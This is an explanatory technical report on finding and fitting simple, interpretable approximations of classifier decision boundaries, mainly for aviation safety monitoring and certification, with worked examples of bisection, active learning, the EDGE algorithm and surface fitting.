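# Simple approximations of classifier decision boundaries for safety monitoring and certification

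## What a decision boundary is and why safety engineers want a simple one

A classifier is a program that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, or safe and unsafe. Its possible inputs form a space with one dimension for each input variable, and the classifier divides that space into regions. The decision boundary is the surface where the assigned class changes. Classifiers that learn from data, especially neural networks, can have boundaries too intricate to draw or to check against a safety requirement. Engineers have therefore tried replacing the boundary with a simpler approximation, or surrogate, such as a plane, a curve with a few coefficients, a box, an ellipsoid or a short set of rules. Aviation has taken this idea furthest. Engineers there want to warn people in real time that a flight is drifting toward danger, and to give the certifying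 authority, which must accept a system as safe before it flies, something it can examine.

### Scores, thresholds and ties

Most classifiers compute a number before they give a label. For example, a simple spam filter might use only the number of links in a message and the percentage of its letters that are capitals. It doubles the first, adds the second, and sends the message to the junk folder if this score is at least 20. A message with 10% capitals gets through with four links, which give it a score of 18, but goes to junk with six, which give it 22. With five links it scores exactly 20, which puts it on the decision boundary. On a plot of links against capitals, this boundary is a straight line. Raising the threshold to 30 moves the line outward without changing its slope, so more spam gets through and fewer legitimate messages go to junk. Training usually sets the slope, while people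 can adjust the threshold afterwards according to which mistakes they most want to avoid.

When there are more than two classes, the classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest score, as in *How to Explain Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2021). If f_i(x) is the score of class i at input x, the boundary between classes i and j is the set of inputs where f_i(x) = f_j(x) and no other class scores higher. The last condition excludes ties below the top score, which don't affect the classifier's output. The spam filter fits the same scheme if "inbox" has a constant score of 20.

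Someone who sees only the labels, not the scores, can't look for ties. This is usually the case with a black-box classifier, which people can query but whose inner workings are unavailable or unreadable. The boundary can then be defined from labels alone. A point lies on it if every ball around that point, however small, contains inputs of both classes. Where the scores vary continuously, any such point is also a tie.

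Outside small examples, a decision boundary is rarely a straight line. Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Dong and colleagues explain that such a network is linear within each of a great many flat-sided cells, so its boundary consists of flat pieces. Listing these pieces is hard because each unit can be on or off, and a full scan has to go through the combinations. One of the networks that Dong and colleagues trained to sort small pictures of clothing had only 320 hidden units, a tiny number, but these have about 2 × 10^96 on-off combinations. *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps* (2024) describes drawing the boundary directly as generally infeasible, because the space that the classifier divides usually has so many dimensions.

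Aviation has a well-studied example in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system whose neural network advises an aircraft how to respond to an intruder. Its decision boundaries separate one piece of advice from the next. Engineers can map them by querying the network at a grid of points and colouring each point by the advice. But according to *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), nobody knows how dense the grid must be to catch every dangerous behaviour, since a small region of bad advice can lie between two grid points. The paper's tool, ExactLine, avoids this problem by computing the network's output exactly along an entire line, though a line covers only a very small part of the input space.

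### Three surfaces that share a name

The hazard boundary separates conditions in which the real system is safe from conditions in which it is not, and its location does not depend on any classifier's output. The classifier's boundary is a different surface, and much confusion in this field comes from treating the two as one. The simple surface that an engineer fits to either boundary is distinct from both.

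In an invented example with one variable, ground speed at touchdown, an aircraft overruns a short, wet runway at any speed above 150 knots. A classifier trained on past landings switches from "safe" to "unsafe" at 156 knots, and an engineer who fits a simple rule to the classifier gets a limit of 153 knots.

| Ground speed | What happens | Classifier | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 knots | stops in time | safe | safe |
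| 152 knots | overruns | safe | safe |
| 154 knots | overruns | safe | unsafe |
| 158 knots | overruns | unsafe | unsafe |

At 152 knots, the rule and the classifier both label the input safe, but the aircraft leaves the runway. If the reference is the real aircraft, the rule has made a false-safe error, which means it labeled an input safe when the reference shows it is unsafe. If the reference is the classifier, the rule has made no error. At 154 knots, the rule gives a warning that is correct relative to the aircraft but a false alarm relative to the classifier. An approximation's error rate therefore means little without a stated reference.

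The same goes for fidelity, the share of inputs, under a stated distribution, on which the approximation and the classifier agree. Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy, which compares a model with the truth. An approximation with perfect fidelity reproduces all of the classifier's mistakes. Dong and colleagues took a network that sorted the clothing pictures with 88.44% accuracy and replaced its smooth activation functions with straight segments. Accuracy was 86.73% with two segments, 88.13% with three and 88.51% with five. The five-segment copy was more accurate than the original, so the two must have disagreed on some pictures.

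The surfaces also provide different safety information. The classifier's boundary shows what the software will do and how close it is to doing something else. The hazard boundary shows whether the aircraft is in danger, and engineers need physics, simulation or flight records to locate it because they can't find it by studying the classifier. A fitted surface provides only the kind of information its reference does, in a form that is quick to use and easy to read.

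The literature doesn't consistently distinguish decision boundaries from hazard boundaries. *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions* (2025) uses "decision boundary" for the surface between desirable and undesirable states of a system, which this report calls a hazard boundary. For safety-critical work, it calls for a guarantee that the estimate stays within a chosen distance ε of the true surface. A NASA paper, *Decision Manifold Approximation for Physics-Based Simulations*, approximates the surface where simulation runs change from pass to fail, using as few runs as possible. That surface belongs to the simulated system rather than to a trained classifier, and it is a hazard boundary only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

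When a network is part of an aircraft, engineers have to consider both when the network is wrong and when the aircraft is unsafe. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, studies a network that uses a camera to keep an uncrewed aircraft on the middle of the runway. The study is part of a line of NASA work that also fits geometric shapes to safety boundaries. The images that the network misreads may not match the conditions that carry the aircraft off the centreline. For example, a small misreading on a dry, wide runway may do no harm.

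### What counts as interpretable

Here, "interpretable" means only that the boundary has few terms, its variables mean something to an engineer, and the engineer can check it against a requirement without running it on a very large number of inputs. For example, "airspeed plus tailwind must stay below 153 knots" is interpretable because it has two variables and a pilot will recognise their sum as ground speed.

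A definition of explainability that doesn't require a small number of terms is too broad. Dong and colleagues call a model explainable if one can know the global effect of each of its parameters on the output. By this definition, linear and piecewise linear models are explainable and ordinary deep networks are not. But the definition also includes piecewise linear models with far too many pieces for any engineer to read. Dong and colleagues partly concede this by calling such a model "lazy", since it yields an explanation only for the inputs somebody queries. Their more explicit design, DecisionNet, records which side of each flat piece an input lies on and looks up the label that training examples with the same pattern received. It uses the original network if no training example produced that pattern. This is a sensible engineering shortcut but a poor basis for a safety argument, because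 an examiner would ask about exactly those unfamiliar inputs.

Finding meaningful variables takes a separate step. Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020) started from a black-box classifier with high-dimensional input and a large library of quantities that physicists already understand. Their procedure compares pairs of inputs by which one the classifier scores higher. It selects the quantity that puts the most pairs in the same order as the classifier, then repeats the search on the pairs still in the wrong order, until a handful of quantities together reproduce the classifier's decisions. Because the procedure compares order rather than labels, the result doesn't depend on the decision threshold. The method needs a good library of quantities. Aviation has something similar in speeds, heights and separation distances, but far fewer well-understood quantities are available for a classifier of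 raw camera images.

An aviation expert may not want an explanation that is just a list of numbers, even when the variables are familiar. *A Fuzzy-Enhanced Explainable AI Framework for Flight Continuous Descent Operations Classification* (2025) examines a model that classifies flights by whether they followed a continuous descent, in which an aircraft descends smoothly instead of in steps. The paper first uses SHAP, which assigns each input variable a share of the prediction, to find the most important variables. It then turns those into if-then rules, and the reason it gives is that numerical scores often lack a logical structure that people can read.

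According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026), simpler models may overlook critical aspects of air traffic control, while models that perform better are harder to explain. An approximation that omits a variable will look simpler than one that keeps it, but it will be wrong whenever that variable determines the outcome.

### Global and local approximations

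A global approximation imitates the classifier over the whole domain, while a local one imitates it around a single input, usually to explain the classifier's output for that input. The best-known local method, LIME, generates variations on the input, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear model to the outputs.

A curved boundary shows the difference. Suppose that a classifier's safe region is a disc of radius 10 around the origin. Near the point (10, 0), the vertical line x = 10 approximates the boundary closely. One unit up, the gap between line and circle is only 0.05, but six units up it is 2. On the far side of the disc the line is useless. It counts the point (−12, 0) as safe, although the classifier labels it unsafe. Every error the line makes is a false-safe error, because the whole disc lies on the line's safe side. The same is true of any tangent to a convex safe region.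 Someone who needs errors that reject safe inputs instead must move the line inward or use a different shape.

Dong and colleagues want explanations to be global, meaning that for a chosen error δ, the approximation E must satisfy |f(x) − E(x)| < δ at every input x in the domain. At an input where the leading class beats the runner-up by a margin m, the approximation can at worst lower the leading score by δ and raise the runner-up's by δ, so the label is sure to stay the same if m is greater than 2δ. Dong and colleagues conclude that a small enough δ makes the labels agree, but their proof handles one input at a time. If a classifier has continuous scores, margins shrink to zero as inputs approach its boundary. For any fixed δ, the two models may therefore disagree in a strip along the boundary where m is 2δ or less. This means that even a very good global approximation can fail near the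 boundary, where accuracy matters most for safety monitoring.

They also prove that a complete explanation of a classifier is equivalent to its decision boundary. Anyone who knows the boundary and the label of each region knows the classifier's output for every input. This justifies copying the boundary and discarding the scores, although doing so also discards any measure of how confident the classifier was.

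Local methods keep improving. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2026) replaced the linear fit with a non-linear one and cut the root mean square error by an average of 32% over five benchmark datasets. This measure reflects the size of errors but not their direction, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining errors are false-safe. *LAMP* (2026) extracts local surfaces from large language models, using the factors that a model gives as reasons for its answer as the variables. To check that the surface wasn't an artefact of artificial inputs, *LAMP* rewrote the original text to change a factor and tested whether the surface predicted the model's new probability. The surface predicted it with lower error than methods that work word by word.

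A local approximation can explain an alarm that has already sounded, but it can't guarantee how the classifier will behave on the next input. Engineers could refit the approximation every second during a flight, but then an authority could approve only the refitting procedure, since the approximation itself would keep changing.

### The 2019 airspace proposal

Alexander Grushin, Jyotirmaya Nanda, Ankit Tyagi and four colleagues applied the idea of decision boundaries to air traffic as a whole in *Decoding the Black Box*, a paper for the January 2019 SciTech Forum of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) in San Diego. According to its subtitle, the paper aims to extract explainable approximations of decision boundaries from machine-learning models and use them for real-time safety assurance of the National Airspace, the system of airspace, airports and services that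 handles US air traffic.

Only the paper's citation is available here. The proceedings volume, AIAA's *Intelligent Systems* (2019), lists the paper at page 149 and the next one at page 157, so it is at most eight pages long. The listing has no abstract, so it shows what the team set out to do but not the method, data or results. The word "extracting" suggests that the team derived the simple surfaces from already trained models instead of training something simple from the start.

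The same volume lists a companion paper, *Too Fast, Too Low, and Too Close*, by six of the same seven people and one newcomer. It applies long short-term memory to the same safety problem. This kind of neural network processes a sequence step by step and is hard to interpret. One paper may build the opaque predictor and the other make it interpretable, but the titles alone are not enough to confirm this.

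Defense Media Network reports that in 2013 NASA's aeronautics directorate named "real-time, system-wide safety assurance" as one of six research thrusts. Young, Quach and colleagues (2018), in *In-Time Safety Assurance Systems for Emerging Autonomous Flight Operations*, describe such assurance as monitoring, assessment and mitigation, aimed at catching new safety issues before they become hazards. A readable boundary would help with monitoring and assessment because it shows what to watch and where the limit lies.

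### Speed and scrutiny

A simple surface can help warn people in time, mainly because it makes the remaining safety margin easy to calculate. Speed alone is a weaker reason to want one, since a trained network is often fast too. The 320-unit clothing classifier needs about 218,000 multiplications per picture, which a modern chip finishes almost at once. With a flat boundary, calculating the margin takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose an aircraft's airspeed plus tailwind must stay below 153 knots. At an airspeed of 143 knots and a tailwind of 4, there are 6 knots to spare, and if the tailwind grows by half a knot each second while the airspeed holds, the aircraft will reach the limit in 12 seconds. Calculating the margin for a deep network requires a search for the nearest point on its boundary, and the search may miss it.

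A simple boundary can also make it possible to give a reason with each warning. Carnegie Mellon's World2Rules system learns safety rules from airport activity and names the rule that a situation is breaking, according to CMU Robotics Institute's *World2Rules Learns Patterns of Unsafe Aircraft Behavior and Explains Potential Risks*. A controller with seconds to act can do more with a named rule than with a bare alert.

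The second hope is that an authority could check the surface even though it can't check the classifier. Large passenger aircraft must meet a target of no more than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) contrasts this target with the usual practice of testing a network on data kept back from training, which it says can't suffice for an assurance case. Arithmetic supports this, since showing a rate that low with 95% confidence from trouble-free operation alone would take about three billion flight hours, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft. Reading the network instead doesn't help much, because no one can yet fully explain how a deep network reaches its decisions. Collins Aerospace (2023) also points out that no one can trace a network's layers, neurons and weights back to specific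 requirements, a step that regulators' established methods call for.

In 2022, Wei, Nair and colleagues at IBM Research proposed measuring a model's safety by its largest deviation from a reference model already regarded as safe. For simple models such as decision trees and generalised linear and additive models, engineers can compute this maximum directly, whereas a test set might miss the worst case. An authority could record the maximum and require the manufacturer not to exceed it.

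However, the number applies only to the simple model. If the classifier still controls the aircraft, the authority has examined one model while passengers rely on another, and the safety case depends on how well someone can bound the disagreement between the two. If the simple model takes over the safety decision, the relevant reference becomes the hazard boundary instead of the classifier's. That arrangement also has a drawback. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) note in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that handing over to a traditional system at a safety threshold works across many applications but limits what the AI can do.

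## Finding points on the boundary

To fit a simple surface to a decision boundary, engineers first need to locate points on the boundary. If the classifier is a black box, they can do this only by submitting inputs and reading the labels. A trained network returns a label in a fraction of a second, so they can run millions of queries. For the hazard boundary, each query is a simulation or a physical test that may take minutes or hours, so they may be limited to a few hundred. The best method depends mainly on the time per query and the number of input variables.

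### Bisection

Bisection starts from one safe input and one unsafe input. The label must change somewhere on the straight line between them. The engineer queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends still have different labels, and repeats. In the runway example, the classifier labels 148 knots safe and 158 knots unsafe. It labels the midpoint, 153 knots, safe, so the change lies between 153 and 158. Further queries at 155.5 (safe), 156.75 (unsafe) and 156.125 (unsafe) leave a gap of 0.625 knots. Each query halves the gap, so ten queries narrow a segment of length 1 to 1/1024, and twenty narrow it to less than a millionth.

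The search takes the same number of queries for two input variables as for two thousand, since it never leaves one line. But it finds only one boundary point, and if the line crosses the boundary several times, the result doesn't reveal the other crossings. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, plotted a network's output along lines between pictures of ships and planes. Most lines were simple, but some crossed the boundary repeatedly. Even between two ships that the network classified correctly, 11% of lines left the "ship" region on the way. Two safe endpoints therefore don't guarantee that everything between them is safe. An engineer can check by querying the network at regular intervals along the line, and can work out how short those intervals must be from a known limit on how fast the network's score can change.

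A grid is the obvious way to cover the whole domain. At a spacing of 0.01, a grid over the unit square needs 10,000 queries, and one over the ten-dimensional unit cube needs 10^20. At a billion queries per second, the ten-dimensional grid would take more than 3,000 years.

*Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (Sin and Toutounchian, 2025) compared grids with bisection between random pairs of points from opposite classes. With two variables, a grid of 22,500 points took 28 seconds and found 311 boundary points, while bisection on a graphics processor found 100,000 in 0.3 seconds. With ten variables, even a coarse grid of ten values per variable failed because it needed 745 GB of memory, but bisection found 100,000 boundary points in 0.4 seconds. With fifty variables, bisection took 0.9 seconds.

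A fixed number of points covers the boundary more thinly as variables are added. In ten dimensions the boundary is a nine-dimensional surface, and covering a flat piece of unit size at a spacing of 0.01 would take 10^18 points. Sin and Toutounchian saw this effect when they used their boundary points to look for the nearest input with a different label. For a small neural network with two variables, the average distance to the input they found was 1.53, close to the 1.51 that a gradient-based search achieved. With twenty variables it was 2.20, against 0.89 for the gradient-based search. Bisection makes it easy to find a boundary point with little computation, but not to find the nearest one or to map the whole surface.

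### Flip points

Someone with access to a network's weights can also compute its gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest, and use it to steer toward the boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, gave the name flip point to any input on the boundary between two classes. For a network with two classes and a score z between 0 and 1, the closest flip point to an input x is the x̂ that solves

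minimise ‖x̂ − x‖ subject to z(x̂) = 1/2,

where ‖x̂ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. With more classes, the constraint becomes a tie for the top score. On a 2017 laptop, the search took less than a second for a picture and about five seconds for census records that mixed continuous and discrete variables. A follow-up, *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020), added constraints on which inputs count, and points out that any computer able to run a model could also compute its flip points.

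Dividing the score's distance from the threshold by the size of the score's gradient at x gives an estimate of the distance to the boundary without a search. The estimate would be exact if the score were linear. On the network for ships and planes, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found it too small by a factor of about 2 for pictures very close to the boundary, and by 20 or more for some farther away. An engineer who used it as a safety margin would wrongly flag many pictures as too close to the classifier's boundary. The gradient's direction was more useful. Moving along it until the label flipped gave a distance averaging 1.06 times that of the closest flip point, though for 7% of the pictures the path left the set of valid images before it reached the boundary.

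Gradients may also be very small far from the boundary, because the network's output barely changes there. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that a simple gradient attack was much less effective for measuring the boundary around points that weren't reasonably close to the training data.

A search can also stop at a flip point that isn't the closest. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ran several optimisation packages, some found a closer point than others for fewer than 5% of images. Guaranteeing that a point is the closest is NP-hard even for ReLU networks, so the time needed can become impractical as networks grow.

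Recent methods have made the search faster and more reliable without removing that obstacle. *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) first changes one variable at a time, then uses gradients at the most promising points to predict where the boundary lies. It tests many candidates at once and finishes by bisecting back toward the original input. Across 9,000 cases with networks of 2 to 32 layers, DASH came within 5% of the shortest distance found by any of the compared heuristic methods in 94.6% of cases, compared with 41.1% for the next-best method. Its median time was 0.061 seconds. In 3,448 cases an exact solver proved the shortest distance, and DASH was within 1% of it in 82.7% of them.

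The remaining errors can only overstate the safety margin, which is the unsafe direction. If a search finds a flip point 6 knots away, the closest one may be nearer but cannot be farther.

### Choosing the next query

Many simulators provide no gradients, and a single run may take too much computing time for engineers to bisect hundreds of lines. Active learning is meant to locate the boundary with fewer runs. The engineer runs a small, spread-out set of simulations and fits a statistical model to the results. The model scores a large number of untried inputs by how close they seem to be to the boundary, how uncertain the prediction is, or both. The engineer simulates the input with the best score, refits the model, and repeats until the allotted runs are used up or the estimated boundary stops moving.

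One common choice of model is a Gaussian process, which gives both a prediction and a standard deviation for every untried input. The standard deviation is small near inputs that the engineer has already simulated and larger elsewhere. A standard selection formula, the straddle rule, dates from work by Bryan and colleagues in 2005, according to *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (2022). It picks the input x with the highest value of

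a(x) = 1.96 σ(x) − |μ(x) − θ|,

where μ(x) is the predicted output, σ(x) is its standard deviation, and θ is the threshold between safe and unsafe. The factor 1.96 gives a 95% interval around the prediction, and a(x) is positive exactly when that interval straddles the threshold.

Suppose a simulator computes how many metres of runway remain when an aircraft stops, so θ = 0. For one landing, the model predicts 10 metres with a standard deviation of 20, which gives a score of 39.2 − 10 = 29.2. A second landing has a prediction of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, so it scores 9.8. A third has a prediction of 100 metres and a standard deviation of 40, so it scores −21.6. The rule selects the first landing, even though the second seems closer to the boundary, because the first prediction is less certain and simulating that landing would provide more information.

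The straddle rule is a heuristic, and *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation* (2021) lists no theoretical guarantee for it. LSE, a closely related algorithm, has a known upper bound on the number of queries it needs to reach a given accuracy. Bryan and colleagues also warned that the straddle rule can query the edges of the domain too often.

A support vector machine can be trained using only class labels. Training fits a function f whose sign gives the class, and places the surface f(x) = 0 so that the gap between the two classes is as wide as possible. In *Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017) used one to separate safe from unsafe operating conditions for control systems. They chose the input with the smallest |f(x)| to simulate next, because they expected a new label there to change the fitted model most. When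 they chose ten inputs at a time, they also penalised similarity to inputs already in the batch, because otherwise all ten could be close together.

One test used an oscillator that settles down or diverges depending on its starting conditions. A stability proof based on a simple quadratic function wrongly labelled nearly 12% of the domain unsafe. The active-learning loop started with 50 simulations and closely matched the true boundary after 50 more, but without the certainty of a proof.

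Ryu and Wei (2022) combined the two models in *Active Learning Optimization for Boundary Identification Using Machine Learning-Assisted Method*. To test a path planner for automated driving, they measured closeness to the boundary with a support vector machine and uncertainty with a Gaussian process, which produced a more accurate boundary than random sampling. NASA researchers have developed a Bayesian version of the loop for aircraft systems. Boundary sampling can also help in higher dimensions. For a 12-dimensional system, *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) found that it needed about as many samples as random sampling but tended to give lower rates of both types of error.

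*Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) tests known weaknesses of both models. Gaussian processes are less accurate when the output jumps, because they smooth over the jump. In one test, a ball rolls over hilly ground and comes to rest in one of two valleys, so a tiny change in launch speed can move its final position by about a metre. With a budget of 250 simulations, loops that used support vector machines reached an F1 score of 0.97 (1 means no classification errors), but the straddle rule never did.

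The support vector machine's closeness rule keeps returning to the same stretch of boundary. On a wavy boundary in two dimensions, it missed whole stretches and so left larger gaps between the estimated and true boundaries than random sampling did. Betti and colleagues fixed this by simulating a particle that slides along the estimated boundary, then choosing well-spaced points from its path. In tests with two to six variables, their method had a clear advantage over other selection methods from four variables upward. It added about a minute of computation over 200 queries, which is negligible if each query requires a simulation that takes about a minute itself.

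### EDGE: walking along the boundary

Active learning estimates the boundary, but usually does not guarantee how close the estimate is to the true one. *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions* presents an algorithm that provides this guarantee for problems with two variables. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and EDGE collects points from the ε-neighbourhood, the strip of all inputs within ε of the boundary. An inner set of points lies on the safe side and an outer set on the unsafe side, so the boundary runs between them.

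The guarantee comes from the same fact as bisection. If a safe point and an unsafe point are no more than ε apart, the boundary crosses the segment between them, so both points are within ε of it. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Find one safe and one unsafe input, and bisect until they are less than ε apart. These are the first inner and outer points.
2. Draw a circle of radius ε around each. The circles intersect at two points, one in each direction along the boundary. Pick a direction and query the point that lies that way.
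3. Add the new point to the inner set if it is safe and to the outer set if it is unsafe. Either way, it is exactly ε from a point with the opposite label, so it is within ε of the boundary.
4. Repeat with the latest inner and outer points, always in the same direction. If the walk leaves the domain, follow the domain's edge in steps of ε until the label changes, then return to the boundary.
5. Stop on coming within ε of the starting pair.

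After the first step, the queries form a chain of equilateral triangles with the boundary running through it. Each query on the walk along the boundary adds a point to one of two lists. Engineers can then fit a formula to these points.

The case study is a standard model of a small power grid, with two of its generators replaced by renewable sources of up to 10 and 7 megawatts. Each query checks whether the grid can absorb a given pair of outputs from these sources without breaking its operating limits. EDGE traced the boundary with 282 queries at a tolerance of 0.1 megawatts and with 2,866 at 0.01. Testing evenly spaced points over the whole range of outputs would take about 7,000 and 700,000 queries at the same spacings. Making the tolerance ten times finer takes about ten times as many queries with EDGE, because it only has to cover the length of the boundary, but a hundred times as many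 with evenly spaced points, because they have to cover the whole area.

The other tests use contours of three mathematical functions that are common benchmarks for optimisation methods. EDGE was compared with a full grid and a support vector machine with active learning. The support vector machine received the same number of queries as EDGE and ran 30 times from random starts. The table gives the results for ε = 0.05. The error is the average distance between the sampled and true boundaries, summed over the inner and outer sets.

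| Test function | EDGE queries | Grid queries | EDGE error | Grid error | Support vector machine error (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock | 1,948 | 58,081 | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.600 |
| Goldstein–Price | 2,262 | 94,221 | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.530 |
| Beale | 1,903 | 67,721 | 0.055 | 0.054 | 0.374 |

EDGE matched the grid's accuracy with about a thirtieth to a fortieth of the queries. Its lead over active learning is harder to interpret because the support vector machine kept its default kernel settings, whereas Betti and colleagues retuned theirs after every round. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap. EDGE also needs enough queries to trace the whole boundary. With 200, it could complete the Rosenbrock contour only at a tolerance of about 0.5, on a domain 12 units wide. Active learning can give a rough picture of the whole boundary with that many queries.

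Although every point on the walk is guaranteed to be close to the boundary, the walk may miss parts of the boundary entirely. For example, a strip of unsafe conditions much thinner than ε could pass between two neighbouring safe points without any query landing in it.

Step 2 limits EDGE to two dimensions. Two circles meet at two points, one forward and one back. In three dimensions, two spheres meet in a circle of candidates, and the boundary is a surface that a single walk cannot cover.

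### Pockets, noise and impossible inputs

The most dangerous failure is missing an unsafe pocket that is disconnected from the boundary already found. EDGE follows one curve and stops when it returns to the start, so it never searches for a second. Betti and colleagues acknowledge that their method refines a piece of boundary the initial samples already identified, and that there is no obvious reason it would discover another. Anyone who relies on the resulting surface will make false-safe errors throughout the pocket.

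Random queries reduce the risk of missing a small pocket but don't eliminate it. A circular pocket of radius 0.05 covers about 0.8% of a unit square, and 300 random queries would miss it about 9% of the time. In ten dimensions, a ball of the same radius fills only about one part in four trillion of the unit cube, so random queries would almost certainly miss it.

The engineer can check for missed unsafe pockets by testing random queries from the region estimated to be safe, without using those queries in the search. If 3,000 of them all turn out safe, the engineer can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of that region is unsafe. This limits the total size of any missed pockets but doesn't show that there are none. Any query that turns out unsafe can be the starting point for a new bisection.

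Data collected during the search can't replace this test. Quindlen and colleagues tried cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data and tests the model on it. As they added simulations, the estimated error rose even though the true error fell, because the new points clustered near the boundary, where classification is hardest. An independent random set gave an accurate estimate.

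Bisection can also fail when answers are noisy. A trained network normally gives the same label each time it sees the same input, but a simulation with random gusts may not. One wrong answer early in a bisection discards the half that contains the boundary, and later queries can't recover it. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that ten in a row are all correct is only 35%. Repeating each query five times and taking the majority answer raises that chance to 92%, but requires fifty queries instead of ten.

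A check that takes fewer queries is to repeat only the final two several times. If the ends of the segment don't keep their opposite labels, the search must restart from a wider segment. The EDGE paper suggests choosing ε large enough to absorb the variation, which helps with uncertain labels near the boundary but not with a wrong answer far from it. A Gaussian process can model the noise, as in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024), which treats each observation as the true value plus a random error.

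When the real system is random, the boundary needs a new definition, such as the inputs at which the probability of an overrun reaches 1%. A single run can't show which side of that boundary an input is on. It takes about 300 runs without an overrun to be 95% confident that the probability at one input is below 1%.

Finally, a search can return points that no real system could reach. For example, the midpoint between a single-engine light aircraft and a twin-engine airliner has one and a half engines. A classifier will still label it, and a surface that engineers fit to such points will follow the boundary in regions that don't matter, which may make it less accurate in the regions where real systems operate.

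The basic check is to test every boundary point against the limits on each variable. Sin and Toutounchian search first and then remove the points that break the limits. If none remain, they let only the continuous variables change, each by up to 20%. Pal and colleagues instead enforce the limits on every candidate during the search, so they don't query points they would later discard.

Limits on single variables don't catch impossible combinations. For example, a speed and an altitude may each be within range, but the aircraft would stall flying that slowly at that height. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) points out that crossing a nearby boundary can lead into a region with little data, so engineers should also measure how far each boundary point is from the nearest recorded flights. They should check unusually distant points against the aircraft's performance equations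 and discard only those that are physically impossible, because a rare emergency would also be far from any recorded flight.

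## Fitting planes, curved surfaces and enclosing shapes

Once engineers have points on a boundary, they choose a family of surfaces, such as planes or spheres, and look for the surface in that family that best fits the points. A surface with few coefficients is easy to understand but may not bend where the boundary does. A more flexible surface can follow the boundary closely but takes more data to fit and more time to check.

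### Surface families and their cost

The simplest family is the hyperplane, which is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat plane in three. Its equation is w·x = b, where x is the input, w holds one weight for each of the d input variables, and b is a threshold. Multiplying both w and b by the same nonzero number does not move the surface, so only d of the d + 1 coefficients are independent. The table gives the number of independent coefficients for other common surfaces.

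| Surface | Formula | Independent numbers | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperplane | w·x = b | d | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Four planes joined | wⱼ·x = bⱼ for j = 1 to 4 | 4d | 8 | 40 | 400 |
| Sphere | ‖x − a‖ = R | d + 1 | 3 | 11 | 101 |
| Ellipsoid | (x − a)ᵀA(x − a) = 1 | d(d + 3)/2 | 5 | 65 | 5,150 |
| General quadratic | xᵀAx + w·x = b | d(d + 3)/2 | 5 | 65 | 5,150 |

In these formulas, a is the centre of the shape, R is its radius, and A is a symmetric d × d matrix of coefficients. An ellipsoid is a sphere stretched by different amounts in different directions. A general quadratic has as many independent parameters as an ellipsoid, but it can also describe open surfaces such as parabolas.

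The count for both grows with the square of d because the formula has a term for every pair of variables. With ten variables, 45 of the 65 numbers are coefficients of products of two different variables, and an engineer may struggle to explain what a product such as crosswind times flap setting means. Leaving out these products reduces the count to 20, but then an ellipsoid's axes have to line up with the variables.

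When engineers join several planes, an input counts as safe only if it lies on the safe side of all of them. The joined planes can follow a curve, and each one is as easy to interpret as a single plane, but using more planes requires more training data. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025), which uses joined planes as safety constraints, relies on a theorem about how flexible such shapes are. Their flexibility, and with it the number of training examples needed, grows roughly as t log t / γ², where t is the number of planes and γ is the gap between the classes. Going from four planes to eight roughly triples the number of examples needed, and halving the gap roughly quadruples it. The theorem assumes that the planes can separate the classes perfectly.

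The choice of shape also affects how easily a monitor can calculate the safety margin. The distance from a safe input to a hyperplane is (b − w·x)/‖w‖, and for joined planes it is the smallest of these distances. From inside a sphere, the distance to its surface is R − ‖x − a‖. The distance to an ellipsoid has no such simple formula, so the monitor has to run a short numerical search.

### A worked example

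Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed over the unit square and a classifier labels them unsafe when x2 + x1² exceeds 1. The boundary is the curve x2 = 1 − x1², and the unsafe region above it covers one third of the square. All errors below are relative to this classifier's labels.

Sampling this curve at evenly spaced values of x1 and fitting a line by least squares gives x2 = 7/6 − x1. The line disagrees with the classifier on 5.0% of the square, a fidelity of 95%. For x1 between 0.21 and 0.79 it runs below the curve, which causes false alarms on 3.2% of the square. Toward both ends it runs above the curve and makes false-safe errors on 1.8%. These errors cover 5.5% of all unsafe inputs, and most of them are in the bottom right corner. For a system that often operates in that corner, the line's error rate would be much higher than 5.0%.

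Least squares gives gaps above and below the curve equal weight. An engineer who wants no false-safe errors can lower the line to x2 = 1 − x1, which joins the two ends of the curve and stays below it in between. This cautious line raises false alarms on

∫₀¹ (x1 − x1²) dx1 = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

of the square, or 16.7%. That is a quarter of all safe inputs, and no other straight line without false-safe errors does better.

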